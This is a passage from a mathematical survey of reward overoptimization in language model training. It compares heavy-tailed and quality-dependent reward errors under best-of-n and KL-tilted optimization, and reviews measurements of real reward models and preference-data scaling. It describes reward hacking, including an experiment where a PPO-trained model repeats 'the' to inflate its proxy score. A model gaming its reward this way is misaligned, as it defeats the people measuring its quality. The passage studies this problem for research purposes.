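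By Theorem 2, if the tails are light, the mean stays bounded whenever K does, and it returns to its original value as K goes to zero. The entropy inequality above gives a short proof, using any t for which Z is finite.

Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which choose one token at a time rather than setting the probabilities of whole answers directly. For any target distribution over complete answers, a model that gives each next token its conditional probability under the target reproduces the target exactly. A policy can therefore multiply the probability of every answer scoring above m by the same factor, at the same total K. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the proxy is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed, there are policies whose K approaches zero and whose proxy reward goes to infinity, while their gold reward approaches a value no higher than the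 base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Under a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective U − τ·K has no maximum, and the exponentially tilted policy does not exist for any λ above zero. Kwa and colleagues think that K and the proxy reward would more likely both grow during training, which might let V grow too. If developers hold K fixed, V has an upper limit, and the researchers expect it to end up near the base level. They argue that a policy can raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme without increasing K, so using K for good answers brings little benefit. They consider this plausible but do not prove it. A real model with a length limit also has finitely many possible answers, so its error is never strictly heavy-tailed, and the theorem is a guide only up to the largest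 error among those answers.

They did produce the effect artificially, by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as V and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later the model repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that other settings, such as clipping the reward, would have prevented this.

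Best-of-n cannot do the same thing, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as before. Its error can grow only as fast as the largest of n draws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^q) up to scale. Here q = 2 is the sub-Gaussian case, q = 1 the exponential one, and q below 1 allows heavy tails. They bound the best-of-n gain by a multiple of (log n)^(1/q). For large n, d² is about log n, so the growth in d follows directly:

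| Upper tail of the error | Largest gap for any policy at distance d | Growth of the gap under best-of-n, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | √2·σ·d | like d |
| Exponential type | √2·σ·d + c·d² | like d² |
| exp(−√x) | no limit | like d⁴ |
| Power law x^(−3) | no limit | like exp(d²/3) |

The last row follows from the largest of n power-law draws, which grows like n^(1/3).

An example from Zhang and colleagues, restated for policies, shows why KL fails in the third row. The policy uses best-of-n on a random fraction 1/log n of its answers and the base policy on the rest. KL divergence is convex, so K stays below 1 nat for every n. With a tail of exp(−√x), the error grows like (log n)² on the best-of-n answers, so the overall error grows like log n, without limit.

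Zhang and colleagues propose penalizing the Rényi divergence instead of K, because it gives more weight to large probability ratios. At order 2 it equals log(1 + chi-squared). For the power-law construction in the earlier table, it rises from 9.2 at m = 100 to 18.4 at m = 1,000,000, while K falls almost to zero. The best policy at order 2 reweights each answer's base probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and drops answers below the threshold. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under tilting it grows exponentially. With a limit on the Rényi divergence, the proxy gain stays finite for every sub-Weibull reward. Zhang and colleagues describe this as preventing catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model, but their guarantee covers only the proxy reward U, and the true reward V can still fall back to where it started.

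### Errors that are independent of quality

The bounds so far limit the gap between U and V, but whether gold reward rises or falls also depends on how X and V are related. In the simplest case, X and V are independent.

If V and X are independent, they remain independent after tilting, because exp(λU) = exp(λV)·exp(λX) splits the weight into a factor for each variable. V then has the same distribution as if the policy had optimized V directly with the same λ, and its average rises with λ at the rate Var_λ(V), which is never negative. The error only adds to the divergence K, which is the sum of a part from V and a part from X. This stretches the curve horizontally but cannot turn it down.

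Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 has a stronger conclusion, that the average of V goes to infinity as the penalty goes to zero. As printed, it requires only that X and V are light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that U is continuous. The heading above the theorem and the paper's discussion of limitations both mention independence, but the theorem does not, and it is false without it. For example, if V is normal and X = −2V, then U = −V, so every printed condition holds, but optimizing U drives V to minus infinity. The printed proof never uses independence, and its last step assumes the infinite limit it is meant to prove.

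Even with independence added, the theorem holds only if both tails also shrink faster than every exponential. For example, suppose V is standard normal and X is an independent exponential with mean 1. The tilted policy then exists only for λ below 1, and the average of V under it equals λ. Gold reward is 0.5 at d = 0.66 and 0.9 at d = 2.7, and it never reaches 1, however large K becomes.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace tilting with threshold sampling and assume that V and the error X are independent. In Theorem 6, X has a tail that shrinks faster than every exponential, and V has no upper limit. As the threshold m on U rises, the average of V among the answers that pass it goes to infinity. In Theorem 5, X is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of m. The average of V then returns to its value under the base policy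 as m rises, because when the sum of two such variables is very large, almost always one is very large and the other is ordinary, and here the large one is X.

A small example shows the whole curve. Let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X exceed x with probability (0.2/x)³ for x ≥ 0.2.

| Threshold m | Share of answers kept | d | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
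| 1.2 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 in 105,000 | 3.40 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1 in 120 million | 4.32 | 0.51 |

At m = 1.2, nearly all the bad answers are gone. Beyond that, both good and bad answers need a large error to pass, and a good answer's 1-point advantage matters less and less. A heavy tail can therefore produce a hump without any dependence, but unlike the fitted parabola, this hump rises steeply, declines slowly, and ends at the base level.

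Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of best-of-n with n up to 65,536, where V had twice the standard deviation of X in most cases. With a normal error, V rose steadily. In five of the six combinations with a lognormal or Student-t error, V peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined, and in the sixth it peaked at a much larger n. With an extremely heavy-tailed Lévy error, V never rose significantly above zero.

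The best-of-n gold curve never falls as n grows if the error X is independent of the gold reward V and has a log-concave density, meaning that the density's logarithm never curves upward. Normal, exponential and uniform errors all meet this condition, but light tails and independence alone do not guarantee the result. Among answers with proxy score u, the density of V at v is proportional to f_V(v)·f_X(u − v), where f_V and f_X are the densities of V and X under the base policy. Raising the score from u1 to u2 multiplies this expression by f_X(u2 − v)/f_X(u1 − v). If log f_X is concave, this ratio never decreases as v increases, so the average gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises. Increasing n shifts best-of-n toward higher proxy scores, so its gold curve can only rise or stay level.

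Without log-concavity, the curve can fall even when the error is bounded. Suppose V is standard normal and a bug in the reward model adds 10 points to a random 1% of answers.

| n | d | Average V, best-of-n | Average V, tilting at the same d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 2.13 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.50 | 1.61 |

At n = 25, most batches contain no affected answer, and best-of-n picks a good one. At n = 250, most batches contain a few affected answers, and the winner is only the best of those few. At n = 1,000, the winner is the best of about ten affected answers, so its quality rises again. Under tilting, gold reward rises throughout, although it is lower than under best-of-n at first because tilting uses its divergence to favor affected answers. Kwa and colleagues write that light-tailed, independent error prevents overoptimization. That holds for tilting,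 but best-of-n can still overoptimize for a while.

If X is independent of V, average gold reward can fall from a peak under any of the three methods, but it can never drop below the base policy's. Each method multiplies an answer's probability by a weight that never decreases as U rises. An answer of quality v has U = v + X, so its average weight over X never decreases with v.

### Correlation among the top answers

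El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a different criterion. They compute the correlation between U and V among the answers with the highest U, and let the fraction of answers kept shrink to zero. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation approaches zero and a strong one if it is negative. Except in one theorem, they assume that X is independent of V.

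In one weak case, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is exponential. An exponential variable is memoryless, meaning that once it exceeds some level, the excess has the same distribution as the variable itself. Once the threshold passes 1, raising it further therefore doesn't change the distribution of V, and the correlation is exactly zero. If X has mean 0.1, the average of V rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the threshold rises to 1, then stays there.

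In the power-law example above, among answers with U above 1.2, those with V = 0 have a U on average 0.5 higher than those with V = 1. They needed a larger error to pass 1.2, and power-law errors tend to overshoot a higher threshold by more. U and V are therefore negatively correlated within this group, although their correlation is 0.94 over all of the base policy's answers. By the covariance rule for tilting, a slight further tilt within the group would lower the mean of V. The negative correlation doesn't imply that this mean is already below the base level, and here it is still 0.995.

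El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule from cases like this. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The strictest selection allowed under this rule is the top 49% for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. But the rule relies on a bounded gold reward and a thick-tailed error. For normal V and X, the correlation among the top answers also goes to zero as selection tightens, but V still rises without limit. The rule detects when U stops ranking the remaining answers well, which can happen long before or long after V stops improving.

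Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore also track the average of V, and they drop the independence assumption. They use "strong" for a gold reward that falls to its lowest possible value, so the same word has different meanings in the two papers:

| What happens to gold reward | Example | Name in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Name in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
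| Rises without limit, correlation goes to zero | V and X normal | weak | benign |
| Levels off above the base level | V uniform, X exponential | weak | weak |
| Returns to the base level | V uniform, X power law, independent | strong | weak |
| Falls to its minimum | V exponential, X power law, dependent | not treated | strong |

Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart belongs in the third row. Both fitted laws belong in the fourth, because under their formulas the curve drops below the base level and keeps falling.

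### Errors that depend on quality

For jointly normal V and X, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average of V among answers with U above m approaches m·(Var(V) + Cov(V,X))/Var(U). The factor multiplying m is the regression slope of V on U, and it is positive whenever Var(V) > Var(X), whatever the covariance. They conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when both variables are light-tailed, but their theorem supports this only for normal variables with Var(V) > Var(X). If X = −2V, the variables are still normal, but V falls as U rises. In the az − bz² model, both variables are light-tailed and V falls without limit.

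In their heavy-tailed example, the average true reward V falls below its base level. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error X tends to be larger when V is lower, in such a way that X on its own has a power-law tail. For a tail of x^(−3), the average of V among answers with a proxy score U above m approaches 1/m³, which is about 0.00004 at m = 30, so the proxy's highest scores go to the worst answers. A lighter power-law tail makes the average of V fall faster in this example, because the formula that links X to V changes with the tail.

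El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown in 2024 that the fall can be unlimited. In their Theorem 6, −V is exponential with mean 1, so V is never positive. The error X has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, so checking its bias and spread would not reveal the problem. But its tail is thicker for worse answers: the density of X shrinks like x^(−5) for the best answers and closer to x^(−4) for very bad ones. Raising the threshold on U therefore increasingly selects very bad answers, and the average of V goes to minus infinity.

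Kwa and colleagues give a light-tailed example with the same lesson. V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V, yet at high thresholds nearly all the selected answers have V between −1 and 1. Their average V tends to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as the paper states. Answers with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass, and with normal tails this advantage grows without bound as the threshold rises. With either limit, the average V stays bounded however high the threshold is.

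If the reward error depends on the true reward, optimizing the proxy can lower the true reward even when the error has no heavy tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three answers, which the base policy produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A proxy that mixes acceptability with a spurious score ranks the rare, worst answer highest but orders the two common ones correctly, so it looks informative on the base policy's answers. As the policy is tilted further toward the proxy, it converges on the worst answer, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 toward 0.4.

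*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from the recent theorems that a harmful regime is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems alone do not support the first claim, because each derives an outcome from an assumed distribution and none measures how common that distribution is among real reward models. The second claim is weaker where researchers have gold scores, because they can then estimate the best-of-n peak from a pool of answers.

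Kwa and colleagues favor dependent error as the explanation for the fall in the curves of Gao and colleagues. The open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, so they infer that independent error cannot be responsible. They allow that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, might have had heavy-tailed errors. By the arguments above, any fall in V under tilting requires dependence. A fall under best-of-n requires either dependence or an independent error whose density is not log-concave, such as a heavy-tailed one or a rare bug. Neither result covers reinforcement learning.

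An exponential-type error can make the gap between U and V grow like d², with or without dependence between the error and V. But the proxy curve is nearly straight, so the gap can keep growing like d² only if V falls like d² and drops below the base level. If the parabola holds at all distances, large positive errors must therefore coincide with large negative gold rewards. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the upper tail of X among the base policy's worst answers with the tail among its best.

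## Measured reward distributions

Whether the theorems about tails apply to real reward models depends on the error X across the base policy's answers, specifically how rare large overestimates are and whether they tend to fall on bad answers. Measuring X requires both a gold score and a proxy score for each answer, and measuring its tail requires many answers because tail values are rare. Most published measurements cover only one of the two scores.

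### Proxy scores

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark: an OpenAssistant model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts, of at most 133 tokens, that Llama 7B-chat had written starting from five random tokens. The researchers judged the tails with three tools:

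- A normal probability plot sets the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal sample. Normal scores form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends the top of the line upward.
- An exponential probability plot makes the same comparison with an exponential distribution. A line that bends downward means a tail lighter than exponential.
- The Hill estimator averages how far the largest scores exceed a threshold, on a logarithmic scale. For a power-law tail x^(−a) it settles near 1/a as the threshold rises.

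Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked close to normal, though skewed slightly toward low values. The exponential plot curved downward, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were also close to normal.

Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous between a light and a heavy tail. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential plot had an outlier. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail, but a stable value of 0.20 would mean a power law of x^(−5), which is heavy. The estimate is also hard to interpret because adding a constant to every score changes it, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

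They give more weight to the Llama texts, which is reasonable because the theorems concern answers from the base policy, and in practice a base policy doesn't emit random tokens. But the Llama texts were not answers to a shared prompt, so pooling them mixes differences between openings with differences between answers, and best-of-n exploits only the second kind.

Sampling is an inefficient way to find extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search that repeatedly altered a text to raise Starling's score. The best string scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama 7B-chat was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the base policy would have a K of about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.03. (The printed figure, 0.0257, assumes a base average of −0.33, but the paper prints that average as 0.33,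 which would make the gain 0.019.) If the scores were normal, tilting by 13 nats would raise the average by about five standard deviations. The catastrophic policies of the heavy-tailed theorem need strings whose reward is large relative to their negative log-probability, and a string this improbable would have to score about 1,340 to yield one point per nat. Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might find strings that meet this requirement.

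Zhang and colleagues likewise describe widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they added heavy tails artificially in their experiments. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also study the tail of the proxy score for each prompt, but they first scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. They call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum, so their tail parameter is not evidence about rare, enormous errors.

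A sample of answers cannot establish how rewards are distributed among answers too rare to appear in it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two reward models differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of answers, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of the gold reward. A defect confined to the top 1 in 100,000 answers can therefore change the best-of-1,000 result by at most 1% of that range. In the paper's simulations, errors drawn from Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, still gave a gold curve that rose up to n = 512, while errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a clear downturn. Errors can therefore be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense and still cause no visible harm over the range of n that anyone tests.

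### Gold scores

Light-tailed proxy scores U suggest a light-tailed error X but do not guarantee it. If X exceeds some large value x, then either U exceeds x/2 or the gold reward V is below −x/2. The proxy can therefore be light-tailed even when X has a heavy upper tail, if V has a heavy lower tail. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unlikely.

Aouad and colleagues provide a small amount of evidence about how gold rewards are distributed. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and scored 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards. The prompts concerned a scripting problem, modal logic, topics for motivational stories and a railway recruitment exam. All four distributions were skewed toward low rewards, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The story prompt's distribution was the most skewed and had an excess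 kurtosis of 1.19. Excess kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values, and both it and skewness are 0 for a normal distribution.

This is far from a heavy tail, since even an exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. The direction is still interesting, because the best-of-n parabola can hold at every distance only if the gold reward has a thicker lower tail than a normal distribution.

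The skew also affects the start of the curve. For a perfect proxy (V = U), the series derived for tilting has a d² coefficient of one third of the skewness, in units of the standard deviation. A skewness of −0.75 therefore gives V(d) ≈ √2·d − 0.25·d² near the origin, even with no reward error. This expansion must fail at larger d, because the curve for a perfect proxy never turns down. But part of a fitted β may come from the shape of the gold reward, whereas Gao and colleagues attributed β mostly to the proxy failing on extreme answers.

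Neither set of measurements gives the distribution of X or how it varies with V. The two sets also come from different reward models, so they cannot be combined into an estimate for any one pair.

### Why light-tailed proxies still overoptimize

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so they attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality. They propose that a policy optimized for high error may activate features of the proxy that are undesirable by the true standard, so that the answers with the largest errors are also bad answers. They do not know why this would happen and call for research on it. One remedy they suggest is to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about.

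They mention two alternatives, that OpenAI's own reward models have heavy-tailed errors and that better search methods might reveal heavy tails in open reward models after all.

If the error is independent of the gold reward, optimization never takes the gold reward below the base policy's average. A curve that drops below its starting point therefore shows dependence without any measurement of the tails.

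### Scores of correct and incorrect answers

The test is easier on problems with checkable answers. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the error X within each group is the proxy score shifted by a constant. Comparing the two groups' scores therefore shows how the error depends on quality, without using a second reward model with similar weaknesses.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compared the scores that six reward models gave to correct and incorrect answers, using 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases. But the scores of incorrect answers often had the larger variance, except with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model.

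If both groups have normal scores, this pattern produces a rise followed by a fall. At small n the higher average of the correct answers decides the outcome, and at large n the wider spread of the incorrect ones does. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for incorrect answers. With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. A small difference in spread thus decides whether an experiment shows any fall at all.

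However, variance is an imperfect guide to the upper tail. Incorrect answers range from near misses to nonsense, so some of their extra variance may come from low-scoring answers that best-of-n would never choose. The decline in accuracy with n in some experiments, particularly with a reward model called RAMO, is stronger evidence.

Gui and colleagues come closest to measuring the function g(u), the average gold reward at each proxy quantile. They prove that a best-of-n curve cannot have more turning points than g, so any real downturn in the curve implies one in g. In their experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. When the models were given both question and answer, none of the curves had a statistically supported fall up to n = 256. One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, failed when it was given only the answers. Accuracy on the harder problem set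 peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score were correct 3 points less often than average, whereas with the question included they were correct 5 points more often. The missing question may not be the cause, because the fall was no longer statistically supported when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format.

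A further analysis used a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 13 learned reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the eighth of answers with the highest proxy scores was correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on a Python programming task, where accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 6 points at n = 32. Three other models did worse on that task than a random pick as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from. Accuracy fell by 17 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with a 7-billion-parameter Starling model and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

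By the test described above, these code failures are good evidence that real reward errors depend on quality. The Starling result matters most, because Kwa and colleagues had found close to normal scores in the same family of reward model. Near-normal proxy scores evidently don't prevent errors from depending on quality. Gui and colleagues found the same thing more generally when they tried to predict where limiting n would help on held-out data. The spread of the top proxy scores had an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the correctness of the top eighth had an AUC of 0.983. Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.972. These figures are rough, because only 9 of the 130 test cases were positive.

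It does not follow that dependence explains the curves of Gao and colleagues. Most of the tested combinations showed no failure, the tasks were different, and a V that is either 0 or 1 cannot keep falling the way a parabola does. The pools are also smaller than the range of the fitted curves, which extends to d = 3.16:

| Measurement | What it covers | Answers in the pool | d of best-of-n at that size |
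|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | proxy scores | 16,000, no shared prompt | 2.95 |
| Aouad and colleagues | gold scores | 8,192 per prompt | 2.83 |
| Yano and colleagues | proxy scores, split by correctness | 10,000 per problem | 2.87 |
| Gui and colleagues, own experiment | correctness by proxy rank | 256 per problem | 2.13 |
| Gui and colleagues, public dataset | correctness by proxy rank | 32 per prompt | 1.58 |

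### A measurement that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would draw a large pool of base-policy answers for each prompt and give the answers both proxy and gold scores. Researchers could then group answers with nearly equal V and compare the upper tails of U between the groups. Within such a group, U differs from X only by a constant, so this shows the error's tail and its dependence on quality together. They could also average V over all answers above a rising proxy threshold. The explanations make different predictions:

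| Explanation | Upper tail of U among answers with equal V | Average V above a rising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error with a log-concave density | same at every V, no heavier than exponential | rises or stays level |
| Independent error with a heavier tail than V | same at every V, heavier than exponential | may rise, then returns to the base average |
| Dependent error | differs with V | can fall below the base average |

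The pool has to be large because g may fall slowly. In the earlier model that reproduces a parabola with α = 1 and β = 0.25, average gold reward peaks at 1.0 among answers at the top 1 in 430 and is still 0.78 at the top 1 in 60,000. A pool of 60,000 answers per prompt has about one answer at that level. If V has a standard deviation of 1 there, the standard error of the average is about 0.03 with 1,000 prompts and 0.09 with 128.

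At the speed Coste and colleagues reported, generating 60 million answers and scoring them with the proxy would take roughly 3,400 hours on an A100 GPU. The gold model would need to score only the top few hundred answers per prompt and a random sample of the rest. Aouad and colleagues already have proxy and gold scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, which may be enough for weak proxies whose gold reward peaks at small n.

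Reward measurements on samples from the base policy would miss answers that reinforcement learning finds but the base policy almost never produces. To cover those answers, researchers would have to repeat the measurements on samples from successive checkpoints of the trained policy.

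## How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

Part of the reward model's error comes from having too few preference comparisons to train on. With more comparisons, the errors should be smaller, so gold reward should peak at a higher value and after more optimization. Gao and colleagues measured this effect but found no formula for it. Aouad and colleagues later derived a formula and tested it.

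### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter proxies on different numbers of comparisons and optimized against them with best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing on held-out pairs, and best-of-1,000 sampling gained little gold reward. Above that threshold every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not reach the threshold much earlier than small ones. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings, so it may be specific to this setup.

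A small dataset also means few training steps, and either shortage could explain the threshold. To separate them, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over:

| Different comparisons | Passes through the data | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

Extra training passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training for the same number of steps on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. The small proxies were therefore limited by the amount of preference data rather than the number of training steps.

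Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they found some weak evidence for this. But α and β followed no clean trend as the data grew, so the fitted laws cannot predict the peak for an untested dataset size.

### Choosing an answer with M comparisons

Aouad and colleagues reduce the problem to picking one answer from a large collection. The answers' gold rewards are independent and normal, as before, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p, independently of the others. The preference data consist of M pairs of answers, each labeled with the better answer. Whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards or which prompt will come up.

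The base policy picks an admissible answer without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is μ. An informed policy can base its choice on the comparisons and the admissible answers, but its KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over prompts and datasets, must not exceed a budget K.

No informed policy can then gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset, a base policy and a proxy for which optimization gains at least a constant times σ·√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}) if p√(2M) is at least 4. When p stays fixed as M grows, both expressions are of order σ·√(min{K, log M}).

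The smaller of two limits therefore determines the gain. More data does not help when K is small, and more optimization does not help when K is large. In the second case, extra data adds little, because doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons from M to M⁴.

### Why the comparisons limit the gain

The limit from K comes from applying the KL inequality for sub-Gaussian rewards to the gold reward. The limit from M arises because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ, and a policy gains only when it picks an admissible answer that appears in the data.

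Let Z be the largest value of R − μ among those answers, where R is the gold reward, or 0 if none of them is better than average. The gain is at most the average of Z. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the same answers. On average at most 2pM answers are both in the data and admissible, and each contributes exp(t²σ²/2), so

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

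By Jensen's inequality, exp(t·E[Z]) is at most the left side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the expression from the KL argument with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and its minimum is σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The proof holds for any method of fitting a proxy, with noisy or exact labels.

### A dataset that comes close to the limit

To show that a policy can achieve this kind of growth, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons on a small group of m answers, where m is √(2M) rounded down. Comparing every pair in the group takes m(m−1)/2 comparisons, which is no more than M. If the labels are exact, they determine the full ranking of the group.

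The base policy picks uniformly among the group's admissible answers. The informed policy draws s of them at random without repeats and takes the highest-ranked one, where s is e^K rounded down, or the number of admissible answers if that is smaller. This is best-of-n sampling without repeats. Picking the best of s answers instead of a random one adds at most log s to the divergence, so the policy stays within its budget. Its gain is σ times the expected maximum of s standard normal draws, roughly σ·√(2·log s). When K is below log 2, e^K rounds down to 1, so the policy instead draws two answers and takes the better one with probability (1 + √K)/2.

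The construction ranks only about √(2M) answers, whereas the upper bound allows for 2M. Covering 2M answers would mean comparing each one only once, and a single win raises an answer's expected reward by just 0.56σ. This table compares the two when K is too large to matter:

| Comparisons M | Admissible share p | Upper bound on gain | Answers ranked | Gain of the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
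| 600 | 1 | 3.77σ | 34 | 2.10σ |
| 600 | 0.1 | 3.10σ | 34 | 0.81σ |
| 300,000 | 1 | 5.16σ | 774 | 3.17σ |
| 300,000 | 0.1 | 4.69σ | 774 | 2.41σ |

Aouad and colleagues state that their bounds differ by a factor of √2, which comes from comparing log(pM) with log(p√M). The ratio of these logs is 2 when p = 1 and approaches 2 as M grows with p fixed, but it is larger for smaller p. At M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, log(pM) is 8.0 and log(p√M) is 1.7, so the bounds differ by a factor of √(8.0/1.7) ≈ 2.2. The theory therefore determines the growth rate only when a large share of the compared answers is relevant to each new prompt.

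The construction also depends on a base policy that picks only answers the comparisons cover. A real language model almost always writes an answer that nobody has compared. If the compared answers had a total probability of one in a million under the base policy, moving all probability onto them would require a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats.

### Noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues prove a similar result for Bradley–Terry labels, with reward differences divided by a noise scale κ. They again compare every pair in the group, but rank the answers by the fraction of comparisons won. As m grows, the fractions approach their expected values, and the answer with the highest fraction has a reward close to the group's best.

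With noisy labels, the theorem guarantees the growth with log M only for impractically large datasets. At κ = σ and M = 300,000, the proof's bound on the reward lost to ranking mistakes is about 32,000σ, and it falls below 1σ only when M reaches roughly 10^70. For smaller datasets, the proof relies on the gain from a single comparison, which does not grow with M. The actual loss is far smaller than the bound. With 773 noisy comparisons per answer, the win fraction determines a top answer's reward to within about 0.2σ, so the growth with log M should appear at practical sizes too.

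### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a synthetic setup, with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the base policy. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training prompts were 1,000 user questions from the public Arena dataset, about a third of them about coding. For each prompt, they sampled 600 answers and paired them into 300 comparisons.

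The experiments varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Each proxy was trained in a single pass over its data. In the noisy version, the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and computed the best-of-n gold curve up to n = 8,192. The curve's highest point is the observed peak for that proxy. They also repeated the computation on the same pools of answers with exponential tilting instead of best-of-n.

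For each setting they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks of ten models, trying four functions f. This table gives R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, in six of the ten settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M | Adjusted p-value, √(log M) against log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 | 1.000 |
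| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 | 0.392 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 | 1.000 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 | 0.002 |

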